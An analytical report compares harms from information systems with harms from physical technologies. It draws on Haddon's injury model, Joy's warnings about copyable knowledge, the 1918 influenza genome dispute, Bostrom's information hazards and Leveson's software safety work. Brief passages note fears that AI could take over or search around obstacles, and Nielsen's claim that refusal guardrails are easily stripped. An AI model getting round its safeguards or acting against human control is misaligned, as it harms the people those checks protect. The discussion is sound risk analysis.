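# Comparing the risks of information-processing systems with those of physical technologies

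## What is being compared

Explosives, reactors and dams do harm by releasing energy or moving matter, while the effects of software, genetic sequences and artificial intelligence (AI) come from patterns that something stores, copies or computes. Engineers, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this difference creates a different kind of danger. The answer matters because much of safety practice originated in efforts to prevent fires, ruptures, falls and collisions, and it is unclear how much of it applies to information-processing systems.

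Two accidents show the contrast. The St. Francis Dam, in a canyon north of Los Angeles, collapsed just before midnight on 12 March 1928. About 47 million cubic metres of water ran down the valley to the Pacific and killed more than 400 people.

In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when the pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. According to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the approach chart identified the beacon as R, and the pilot typed R into the flight management system, the computer supplying the navigation data. That computer used R for Romeo, a different beacon near Bogotá, and the pilot had to type all four letters to select Rozo. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and struck one, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

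Mechanical energy killed the victims in both cases. At St. Francis the danger was the energy itself, so half the water would have done less damage and an empty reservoir none. The 757 carried roughly the same energy as any 757 arriving safely at an airport. The error was one letter, and the same keystroke would have been harmless with a different database. Leveson lists seven explanations for how the request for Rozo became the letter R, from a hurried crew to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases, and none of them is a broken part.

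### The two classes

In this report, an information-processing system is one whose effects depend mainly on the patterns it stores, copies or computes, whatever it is made of. A physical technology is one whose effects depend mainly on the energy it releases or the matter it moves or transforms.

The word "mainly" matters in both definitions because every information-processing system is also a physical object. A data centre, for example, draws power and can catch fire, and a strand of DNA is a molecule. Physical technologies also use information. A reactor has a control room, and a modern dam has software that opens its gates.

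A rough way to tell information-processing systems from physical technologies is to keep the material and energy the same, change only the pattern, and see how much the effects change. Two identical memory sticks, one holding holiday photographs and the other a computer worm, weigh the same and draw the same current, but plugging them in has very different results. The effects of a reservoir, by contrast, depend on how much water it holds, not on how that water is arranged. The test does not sort everything cleanly. Pathogens fit both categories, and many real systems, such as the airliner at Cali, are physical technologies with an information-processing system added.

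### Harm as energy

The standard account of how physical technologies hurt people is the energy-transfer model, in which an injury happens when energy reaches a body in an amount or at a rate that the body cannot bear. Researchers took a surprisingly long time to develop this model. In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon pointed out that injuries behave much like infectious diseases, with seasons, outbreaks and long-term trends, but he identified the equivalent of the germ as things such as a loose board or a glass-panelled door. The American physician William Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), explains that this was a mistake because a germ is necessary for its disease, whereas injuries can happen without any such object.

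Haddon credits the psychologist James Gibson with identifying energy as the cause of injury in 1961. "Injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange," Gibson wrote, and he sorted the energy into mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical forms. Three months later, Haddon independently reached nearly the same view, but he extended it to cover interference with the body's normal energy exchange. Drowning, carbon monoxide and cyanide injure people this way rather than by delivering energy to the body, and frostbite comes from the absence of heat. Gibson's claim has to be read loosely to include these cases, but it fits most of what people ordinarily call injury as written.

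Haddon also distinguished the energy from whatever carries it. A power line carries electricity to a victim much as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite, and confusing the carrier with what it carries leads to muddled prevention.

Injury depends not only on the amount of energy but also on how fast it arrives, over what area, and how much the body can take. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) cites John Stapp, a researcher who let himself be slowed from 632 miles an hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, an average deceleration of about twenty times gravity. Because he was properly strapped in, he had no permanent injury, whereas a driver who hits a steering column at a small fraction of that speed may die.

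Once harm is a matter of energy getting from a source to a person, prevention becomes a matter of interrupting the trip. Haddon set out ten ways of doing so in "On the escape of tigers", a short piece of 1970. His 1980 paper widened the list from energy to hazards of every kind, with examples for each strategy:

1. Do not create the hazard at all (make no plutonium).
2. Create less of it (slower vehicles, less lead in paint).
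3. Stop it from getting out (pasteurise milk, bolt mine roofs).
4. Change how fast it comes out, or where (brakes, shutoff valves, reactor control rods).
5. Keep it apart from people in time or space (evacuation, walkways around hazards).
6. Put a material barrier in between (surgeons' gloves, containment structures).
7. Alter the hazard's own qualities (roadside poles that break away on impact).
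8. Toughen whatever it may reach (immunisation, earthquake-resistant buildings).
9. Begin countering the damage quickly (freeing trapped miners).
10. Repair and rehabilitate afterwards (physical therapy, rebuilding after a fire).

Mains electricity is a good example because the strategies have worked so well on it. Engineers reduce the energy by using a less hazardous voltage where they can, separate it from people by hanging high-tension wires out of reach, and put a barrier around it by insulating lamp cords. If something still goes wrong, fuses and circuit breakers cut off the flow. A householder can be ignorant, tired or drunk and still get most of the benefit. Haddon called such measures passive and thought they deserved priority over measures that need everyone's continued cooperation. Baker and Haddon report a trial that supports his view, in which viewers on one cable of a community's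 television system repeatedly saw professionally made messages urging them to wear safety belts but wore them no more than before.

The model has lasted. Hulme and Finch (2015), in *From monocausality to systems thinking*, argue for looking well beyond it, to clubs, rules and culture, but still call the idea of energy exceeding the body's threshold foundational to injury control. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, say that Haddon's strategies can help with almost any public health problem, including cigarettes. Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon’s Matrix, and Road Safety* repeats an estimate that American vehicle standards based on the model saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. The precision is hard to take seriously, since nobody can observe how many people would have died without the standards, but the benefit was probably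 large.

### How a signal does harm

Earlier in the same 1961 passage, Gibson wrote that people live in a constant flux of energy, some of which injures them, while limited ranges of it stimulate their sense organs. The light from a page and the sound of a voice are energy in amounts far too small to hurt. A signal is energy of this kind, and it has an effect because whatever receives it responds to its pattern.

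A signal usually does physical harm by triggering the release of energy that is already stored elsewhere, such as in a full reservoir, a fuelled aircraft or a charged battery. A device such as a gate, valve or autopilot releases or steers that energy. The device responds to patterns, so some messages move it and others have no effect. If any of these links is missing, the signal does no harm this way. For example, the reservoir may be empty, the gate may have no motor, or the receiver may ignore the message.

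A dam illustrates how lopsided this can be. Suppose its gates open on an electronic command of 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes), about a paragraph of plain text. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum heat a computer must give off to erase one bit of information. It is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so erasing the whole command gives off at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

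Suppose the command releases a million cubic metres of water, with a mass of a billion kilograms, through a drop of 100 metres. Multiplying mass by gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) by height gives about 10¹² joules, the energy of roughly 230 tonnes of TNT. This is about 4 × 10²⁸ times the Landauer figure.

That factor is somewhat misleading, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to sending it across a valley, and real equipment uses far more energy than the limit. A fairer comparison is between a transmitter that uses one watt for a thousandth of a second and a ten-kilowatt motor that takes ten minutes to raise the gate. These figures are invented but plausible.

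| What uses the energy | Joules | The water's energy is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing 8,000 bits at Landauer's limit | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Sending the command by radio | 10⁻³ | 10¹⁵ |
| Raising the gate | 6 × 10⁶ | 160,000 |

Most of the gap closes once real hardware is included, but the remaining difference matters. An attacker who wants to flood the valley by blowing up the dam has to obtain explosives and carry them there, and both steps are expensive and easy to notice. An attacker who can send a valid command can instead use the energy that the dam's owners have already collected. Measuring a message also doesn't reveal how dangerous it is, because a harmless 8,000-bit command is as easy to send as a disastrous one of the same length. Haddon's second strategy, creating less of the hazard, can therefore do almost nothing about the signal and has to be applied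 to the reservoir, the gate or the connection between them.

The wrong command changes how fast and where the water comes out, but not the amount of energy. The same water could pass through a turbine over a day and generate up to 270,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity without drowning anyone. Haddon's fourth strategy is to reduce harm by changing the rate or location of a release, and the wrong command changes them in a way that causes harm.

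Small causes could have large effects long before computers. A match sets off a barrel of gunpowder, and pulling a rifle's trigger takes well under a joule. The difference with information-processing systems, if there is one, is that their response depends on the pattern of the input. Any sufficiently hot spark lights gunpowder, but the dam's gate moves only for a message of the right form, and a person who has that message can send it from another continent to every gate of the same make.

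### Three questions that people run together

People who compare information-processing systems with physical technologies often conflate three claims: that the two cause harm in different ways, that the expected harm from information-processing systems is larger, and that different safeguards work for each. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

The accidents at St. Francis and Cali differ in mechanism, at least in how they began, but we can't infer the size of the harm from that difference. Expected harm is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. This total can be small even when the mechanism is unusual, and most typing errors hurt nobody. The total can also be larger without a new mechanism. For example, a large reservoir can flood a town and a garden pond can't, though both hold water in the same way.

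Safeguards also depend less on mechanism than they seem to. Haddon stated explicitly that his strategies do not centre on causes. Pasteurising milk protects people even when nobody knows which germs were in it. Baker and Haddon make the same point about roads, where airbags and well-designed guardrails save lives whether a crash began with a drunk driver, a burst tyre or ice. By that reasoning, a mechanical stop that keeps the dam's gate from opening too far protects the valley against a forged command, a mistyped one and a short circuit.

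Haddon's 1980 list covers hazards in general, so its headings fit software fairly easily. Disconnecting a computer from a network is separation, and repairing a flaw before a worm arrives closely resembles immunisation. But the measures under those headings may not work as well for software as they do for electricity. Insulation can simply stop the current, while a filter on the dam's network has to tell the right commands from the wrong ones so that it can let the right ones through.

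There are five competing views on these questions. Some people think copyable knowledge is a new kind of danger, because people can share it without losing it and nobody can reliably withdraw it. Some engineers think software fails differently from physical machines, since it does not wear out and every copy has the same mistakes; Leveson, for one, thinks that accident models based on energy now leave out too much. Some AI researchers focus on goals and argue that a system which searches for ways to get a result can find a path around an obstacle, whereas a flood only runs downhill. Sceptics reply that information technology stays within ordinary limits, because it needs hardware, money, institutions and willing people before it changes much in the world. Others think matter versus information is the wrong division, and that properties such as whether a thing can copy itself, or whether anyone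 can undo its effects, are a better guide to how dangerous it is.

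## The view that copyable knowledge is a new kind of danger

The best-known case for treating copyable knowledge as a danger of its own comes from Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems and designed several of its processors. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies that he thought would shape the twenty-first. These were genetics, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

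1. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale work. This mostly limited them to states.
2. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Knowing how will be enough.
3. Anyone can copy knowledge, and nobody can take it back once it is out.
4. Engineered organisms and self-copying machines multiply after release, whereas a bomb explodes once.
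5. Small groups, or even single people, will therefore be able to do damage that used to take a state.

Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He saw the danger in the know-how rather than in a weapon of mass destruction that someone has to build, store and guard, because anyone with the know-how can make the weapon when they want it. He had in mind people like Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose homemade bombs killed three people over 17 years, and he said we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

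The division between the two centuries is less clear than this suggests. Issues in Science and Technology's *Weapons and Hope* describes nuclear weapons as big bombs possessed by big countries, which is fair. But biology is on both of Joy's lists, as an old weapon and as a new technology. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. According to Joy, it did so because they would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy for rogue states or terrorists to duplicate. If he is right about the reason, the danger he describes is at least thirty years older than his essay, and nuclear weapons look more like the exception.

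### What copying adds

Economists call a thing non-rival if one person can use or copy it without leaving less of it for others. A genetic sequence is non-rival, whereas a laboratory that gives away five kilograms of plutonium has five kilograms less. The genome of the 1918 influenza virus is about 13,500 letters long. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits to store, and the whole genome takes about 3.4 kilobytes, roughly as much as a page of plain text. Someone who steals a sequence by copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

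Non-rival knowledge can still be kept secret. Companies have kept recipes and manufacturing methods to themselves for decades, though anyone who saw them could have written them down. Joy's third step therefore contains two claims: that the knowledge is easy to copy, which is almost always true, and that it will get out, which depends on who has it and what they want to do with it. Joy defended the second claim by contrasting his three technologies with nuclear weapons. Governments could do nuclear weapons research in national laboratories and keep the results secret for a time, while companies were developing his three technologies for ordinary customers, with no clear line between commercial and military uses.

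In the argument, copying knowledge also adds to the danger in a different way from self-replication, by increasing the number of people who could attempt mass murder. Suppose *N* people have the knowledge, each has a chance *p* of attempting mass murder with it in a given year, and each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million and every attempt succeeds (*s* = 1), the yearly chance is 0.1% with a thousand informed people and 63% with a million.

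These numbers are invented, but they show why someone could worry about copying even if almost everybody is harmless. Copying raises *N*, and self-replication raises the damage from each success, but neither changes *s*. When Joy writes that knowledge "alone" will be enough, he is in effect assuming that *s* is close to 1. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, because the other people who try lack the skill or equipment, the 63% falls to 1%. Much of the disagreement about Joy's essay is about the value of *s*.

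### The 1918 influenza genome

Five years later Joy had a real example of the danger. In October 2005 two teams of scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people, and the US Department of Health and Human Services put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Within days the inventor Ray Kurzweil called for its removal, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). Kurzweil was a surprising ally for Joy. A conversation with him had first alarmed Joy about the future, and Kurzweil says in Partisan Review (2002) that people often paired them as the optimist and the pessimist.

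In *A recipe for destruction*, a *New York Times* column, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They wrote that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb, and they considered the genome worse because using it requires no rare material, while even a perfect bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. They also expected the virus to kill more people, putting the deaths from an atomic bomb in a modern city at up to a million and those from a highly contagious and deadly virus in the tens of millions, with some estimates in the hundreds of millions.

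They were right about the materials, but their comparison is less fair about the skill required. It depends heavily on how hard it is to make the virus from scratch, which they conceded would be "difficult, but far from impossible". Laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, practical skill learned by doing that can't be fully written down, and GenBank doesn't supply it. The death tolls are also a rough guide, since doctors in 1918 had neither antibiotics nor influenza vaccines.

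Supporters of publication argued that the sequence would help scientists around the world detect and defend against future pandemics, including avian flu. The journal *Science* had required the sequence's release as a condition of publishing the research. Kurzweil and Joy proposed a compromise in which scientists would publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might partly explain why the virus was so deadly, and share the full genome only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They also wanted a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against new viruses. They admitted that the genome would be hard to withdraw once it had been published.

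As of October 2026, nobody appears to have used the sequence to start an outbreak in the 21 years since it was published. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even if such attacks came at random at a steady average rate of one every seven years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 21 years (*e*⁻³). It is evidence against frequent attacks, but Kurzweil and Joy were worried about a single one.

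### Data hazards and idea hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the kinds of risk that people were arguing about in 2005. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and sometimes knowing that somebody else has succeeded is enough.

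Data is much easier to keep secret than ideas are. The United States could lock up its bomb drawings, but after Hiroshima physicists everywhere knew that a bomb would work. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, though its spies had also obtained a good deal of data, so the case isn't a pure example of an idea hazard.

Kurzweil and Joy's compromise treats the influenza genome as a data hazard, which scientists can deal with by withholding the file. But the announcement that scientists had rebuilt the virus was also an idea hazard, and would have been one even if the genome had been withheld. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which someone increases a risk by drawing attention to information that is already public. A column in a national newspaper that describes a GenBank entry as the design of a weapon of mass destruction fits this description well. Bostrom adds that clumsy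 attempts at suppression often backfire, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom's categories show that stopping dangerous knowledge from spreading can mean several different tasks, some of them close to hopeless. He deliberately leaves open how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information, so his categories don't settle whether Joy was right.

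### Nielsen's version

Joy worried about knowledge that people already had or would soon have, whereas the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), worries about a machine that would produce it, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nielsen thinks such systems would be dangerous even as obedient tools, because they would greatly speed up our understanding of the world, and he holds that understanding is always "dual use". Many others who fear such systems expect them to take over.

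Nielsen's main example is physics. Relativity and quantum mechanics helped to produce modern medicine, materials and computing, as well as nuclear weapons. He thinks the benefits and dangers of such knowledge can't be separated, because understanding what matter is made of lets people do more with it, for good or ill. He then asks whether there is a trivially easy recipe for ending humanity that people have not been intelligent enough to find. If one exists, a superintelligence might find it for anyone who asks.

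Joy's remedy was for people to relinquish the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This assumes that they can tell in advance which kinds will lead to those technologies. If Nielsen is right, they mostly can't, and a machine that advances every science at once makes it even harder to choose what to limit.

Nielsen also doubts that careful design would solve the problem. AI companies train their systems to refuse harmful requests, but he thinks others can easily remove these guardrails, and that anyone who learns to build a safe system also learns most of what they need to build an unsafe one. In his words, AI systems are "mostly made up of ideas", whereas the capital cost of nuclear weapons and the scarcity of fissile material make it at least plausible to enforce limits on them.

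The most capable AI systems, however, also need huge amounts of money and hardware. In 2026 only a few companies can pay for the data centres that train them, so they look more like the old weapons Joy describes than the new ones. Nielsen answers that the cost falls. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took a large team and a lot of money, but by 2023 small open-source groups were getting better results on modest budgets. The expense therefore slows the spread of these systems without preventing it. The delay is still useful because people working on defences can use the strong systems first.

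The recipe is the weakest part of the argument. Nielsen says only that nobody has shown there isn't one, which is true but doesn't establish how likely one is to exist. A recipe that needs a good laboratory and ten years of practice would also be much less frightening than one that needs only a kitchen. He is fairly open about this. As a young man he believed in the population bomb and other catastrophes that people then averted or postponed, and he writes that it's easy to confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution".

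### Whether society gets in the way

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) argue in *Don't Count Society Out* that Joy made an old mistake, which they call tunnel vision. Technology and society shape each other, they say, so forecasters who extrapolate from the technology alone are usually wrong. For example, in 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light private houses and that families would travel by nuclear rocket. A 1945 book claimed that replacing 30 million cars with atomic ones would not be very difficult. In 1974 experts still expected about 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there turned out to be about 100.

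Brown and Duguid's older example is Thomas Malthus, who argued in the eighteenth century that population grows geometrically while food production grows only arithmetically. If population doubles every 25 years, after 200 years it is 256 times as large, while food production has grown only ninefold. In fact, the world's population grew about sixfold, farming became far more productive, and people in cities chose to have smaller families. Brown and Duguid point out that Malthus's error did harm by giving nineteenth-century Britain a justification for treating the poor harshly. They worry that exaggerating a technological threat could harm civil liberties in the same way.

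Genetic engineering had already met resistance from society by the time they wrote. Regulators and courts were slowing it in Europe, and protesters were confronting seed companies in India. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, and was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with contaminated crops.

Joy can answer much of this. Somebody has to build household reactors, atomic cars and power stations one at a time, usually with a permit and always for a customer. The malicious person Joy fears doesn't need customers. Farmers can pull up a field of corn, but no regulator can remove every copy of a file that ten thousand strangers have downloaded. The history of failed forecasts is therefore better evidence of how quickly an industry will grow than of what one such person could do with a published method.

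Brown and Duguid do better against the step about self-replication. Nothing copies itself in a vacuum, they argue, and people can often change the surroundings on which a replicator depends, as they did with sanitation and public health rules. An invasive seaweed was spreading off the coasts of France and California because it had found a suitable place without predators. Artificial replicators would start out fragile and dependent on carefully controlled conditions. (How far physical limits would hold back grey goo, the imagined swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the living world, is a separate matter.)

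This argument is persuasive for machines but less so for germs, because their environment is the human body. Brown and Duguid suggest that a virus that is too efficient will kill its host and be unable to spread. But a virus only has to infect another person before its host dies, and HIV killed most of its untreated hosts and still spread across the world. They also rely on scientists to monitor each other, which helps with laboratories but not with someone working alone. They concede that individuals who cut themselves off, like Kaczynski, can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy's central argument is that such individuals may become able to threaten all of society.

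They are a little unfair to Joy about remedies. They present his solution as principled scientists refusing to do dangerous work, but he also asked for international verification modelled on the treaty against biological weapons, which is a social response of the kind they recommend. They conclude that warnings like his can prove false because people act on them, which, as they say, is a reason to listen to him.

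### Dyson's objection to the remedy

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001 and described the exchange two years later in The New York Review of Books. He accepted more of Joy's argument than Brown and Duguid did, agreeing that the dangers were real and that they came from the growth of biological knowledge rather than from any particular gadget. But he rejected the idea that governments or international bodies should decide in advance which knowledge people may pursue.

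Dyson supported his view with two historical cases. The first began in the 1970s, when biologists learned to splice genes and two of them, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg, called for a halt until the risks were clearer. Laboratories everywhere stopped for ten months, agreed on rules for containment, banned the most dangerous experiments and then resumed. Dyson could find no serious health hazard from this work in the twenty-five years that followed. In the second case, Richard Nixon shut down the American biological weapons programme in 1969 after the biologist Matthew Meselson persuaded Henry Kissinger that it endangered the United States more than its enemies.

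Dyson also quoted John Milton, who in 1644 asked Parliament not to require licences for printing. Books at that time helped to start religious wars, so the fear of them had some basis. Milton accepted that authorities might punish a book after it had done harm, but he opposed stopping it beforehand, because the same freedom produces both virtue and vice. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument.

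Punishment after the fact works only if people survive the harm and the damage is small enough to learn from. Dyson's own best example doesn't fit Milton's rule either, because the gene-splicing biologists stopped before anything had gone wrong. They stopped voluntarily, which matters to Dyson, but the moratorium worked because few people could do the experiments and most of them cared what the others thought. In a later essay, which a critic quotes in The New York Review of Books, Dyson looked forward to a "domesticated" biotechnology that housewives and children would play with. If that happened, it's hard to see who would call a moratorium or who would hear about it.

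The history of weapons treaties also offers some support to both Joy and Dyson. Both admired the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Dyson acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated it on a large scale until 1991, but he still thought the world was better off with it, because it gives governments legal grounds to act when they discover a weapons programme. He is probably right, but that is much less than the relinquishment Joy had in mind.

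### Joy's forecasts in 2026

Joy put dates on several of his expectations, and enough time has passed to check most of them.

| What Joy expected in 2000 | The position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000, by 2030 | Roughly true of specialised AI chips |
| Molecular electronics mature and very profitable by about 2010 | Did not happen; silicon kept its place |
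| A breakthrough to assemblers, tiny machines that can build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by about 2020 | Did not happen |
| Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Software far ahead of robot bodies |
| Genetic engineering able to produce a deliberate plague (no date) | The tools have spread widely; no known case |

Joy's forecast about computing power is the most impressive. A good personal computer in 2000 did about a billion calculations a second, and one of the chips that AI companies now buy in bulk does about a million billion, though at lower precision. Joy got the number right, but he expected molecular electronics to replace conventional chips. Manufacturers instead reached it with smaller silicon transistors and by doing many calculations in parallel.

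Nanotechnology has been the clear failure. Dyson wrote in 2003 that nothing remotely resembling an assembler had appeared, and that remains true. Kurzweil might still argue that it needs more time. In Partisan Review he recalls a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed, but only at the current pace of progress, which he thought was doubling every ten years. If so, a hundred years of progress would take about thirty, and the machines would arrive in the early 2030s, but there is little sign of them.

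Joy's critics predicted the progress of intelligent machines less accurately than he did. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old, and they mocked language processing as forever just around the corner. Although they had warned against extrapolating from rapid progress, they assumed that slow progress would continue. People now talk to computers in ordinary language every day and have them write software.

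Still, the AI that arrived doesn't fit Joy's argument very well. It took enormous facilities to build, and it came as software rather than a species of robots. Joy considered runaway copying in computer networks a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. He was much more afraid of things that replicate in the physical world.

Genetics fits Joy's argument best. The sequences are public, companies sell made-to-order DNA, and gene editing has become routine laboratory work, so his second and third steps look stronger than they did in 2000. The plague he warned about hasn't happened, but the record doesn't show whether this is because of the skill required, the rarity of people who would want one, or luck. Biologists have also tried something close to relinquishment. In 2024, a group that included some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, organisms built from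 mirror-image versions of life's molecules, urged everyone not to make them because immune systems might not recognise them. To make that case, they had to explain the danger publicly in *Science*.

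## The view that software fails differently from physical machines

Joy mainly feared people who would misuse knowledge on purpose. Some engineers focus instead on accidents. They argue that the usual ways of making a physical machine safe, such as testing it and fitting a backup, work much less well on software.

The computer scientist David Parnas made a well-known version of this argument in June 1985, when he resigned from a government panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative. This missile defence programme followed President Reagan's 1983 call for scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and it needed software to detect, track and destroy incoming missiles. With his resignation, Parnas submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust that software. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft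 and had no general objection to defence work.

### Beams and programs

Parnas (1985) writes in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that most traditional engineering deals with analog systems, whose behaviour follows continuous functions. A small change in the input to such a system always causes a correspondingly small change in the output, so there are no hidden surprises.

Suppose a steel beam rests on a support at each end and sags by 2 millimetres with 100 kilograms at its middle and by 4 millimetres with 200. The sag is proportional to the load, so the beam will sag by 3 millimetres under 150 kilograms. An engineer can confidently predict the sag for any load between the two tested, without trying it.

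Suppose a lift's control program has a line that stops the lift from moving if the load is > 1,000 kilograms. If the programmer types < by mistake, the lift won't move with one person aboard but will move when it is overloaded. A wrong symbol in the greeting on the lift's display would do no harm, so the size of a programming mistake is almost no guide to the size of its effect. Tests can also miss a mistake. If a leftover line of code makes the program go wrong only at exactly 150 kilograms, tests at 100 and 200 won't reveal it.

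Parnas argues that software fails differently because neighbouring states of a program need not behave alike. The number of states alone doesn't explain the difference, since a digital system has a finite number of separate states while an analog system has infinitely many. Before computers, engineers could manage these differences between neighbouring states because their digital systems had few enough states to test them all.

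Even a small program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that takes two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. With a third number, testing every combination at the same rate would take 2.5 trillion years. These figures assume that the program keeps no data between runs. A program with one kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states, a number with 2,467 digits.

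Computer chips have huge numbers of states too, but they consist largely of many copies of small circuits. Engineers can test one small circuit exhaustively and rely on the repetition. Programmers seldom have a good reason to repeat the same code, so software lacks this structure. Parnas thought this difference was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

The counting exaggerates the difficulty somewhat. If the lift program treats every load above 1,000 kilograms the same way, a few tests will cover all of those loads. But the tester has to know that the program does this, and the programmer may have got exactly that wrong.

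Mathematical proof is an alternative to testing. Parnas wrote that the methods of 1985 could not handle even small software systems. He was too pessimistic about their future. By 2009 an Australian team had proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. But such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and the specification itself can be unsafe.

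### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Unsafe specifications are central to the work of Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who analysed the crash at Cali. She describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer responded as specified. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water kept flowing at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

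The computer followed its instructions and no component failure caused the accident, so more reliable parts would not have prevented it. Leveson calls this a system accident, one caused by interactions between parts, as opposed to a component failure accident. She thinks most accidents involving software are system accidents.

Leveson also objects to the energy-transfer model, because lost or incorrect information can cause losses without injuring anyone. NASA's Mars Polar Lander is an example. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as expected. Leveson writes in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. Although the crash released energy, NASA lost money and years of science.

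Software also doesn't wear out. Engineers can run a thousand bearings until they fail and use the results to estimate how long the next one will last. A program runs the same way the millionth time as the first, and any mistake in it has been there since someone wrote it or last changed it. The chance that it will go wrong is mostly the chance that it will receive an input that exposes a mistake, and this can change suddenly if someone moves the program to a different machine. Leveson therefore objects to safety diagrams that contain a box marked "Software Fails". She regards software as a machine's design without the physical machine, and questions what it would mean for a design to fail.

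### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not a part has broken. Safety, on this view, is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure how reliable a valve is on its own, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. An analysis of the English reactor along these lines would go roughly as follows:

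1. Choose the loss to prevent and the dangerous state that leads to it. Here, an overheated reactor releases chemicals.
2. State the constraint that keeps the system out of that state. Cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst is.
3. Find whatever is supposed to enforce the constraint, and check that it has a goal, a way to act, a model of the process it controls and feedback about the state of that process.
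4. Look for ways the control could go wrong, such as an unsafe command, a command that has no effect, or missing feedback.
5. Do the same for the people and organisations above it, from project managers to regulators and legislators.

The reactor's computer controlled both valves, but none of its instructions linked them. Leveson's remedy is a rule that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The fifth step traces the failure to whoever decided that freezing the controls was a safe response to every fault.

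The model in the third step is probably the most useful part of STAMP. A thermostat's model may be a single temperature, while an air traffic controller needs a detailed picture of the sky. Many accidents happen because the model doesn't match reality, as when the lander's software registered a landing while the craft was still 40 metres up. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes another example, in which a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front as part of a planned test. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software chose a missile in a better position, which was live. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute one missile for another.

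Any analyst can easily describe an accident afterwards as a missing constraint, so STAMP's success in explaining old accidents is weak evidence for it. Finding hazards in advance is better evidence. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used a method based on STAMP to look for ways its new system could launch an interceptor by mistake. Leveson illustrates the results with a fictional version of the system. In one scenario, the computer enables a launcher to fire, then identifies the target as friendly and sends a second command to disable the launcher. The commands travel on separate channels, so a delay could make them arrive in the wrong order and leave the launcher enabled. Leveson says such methods have proved much more effective than older ones in evaluations, but she invented STAMP and is not a neutral judge.

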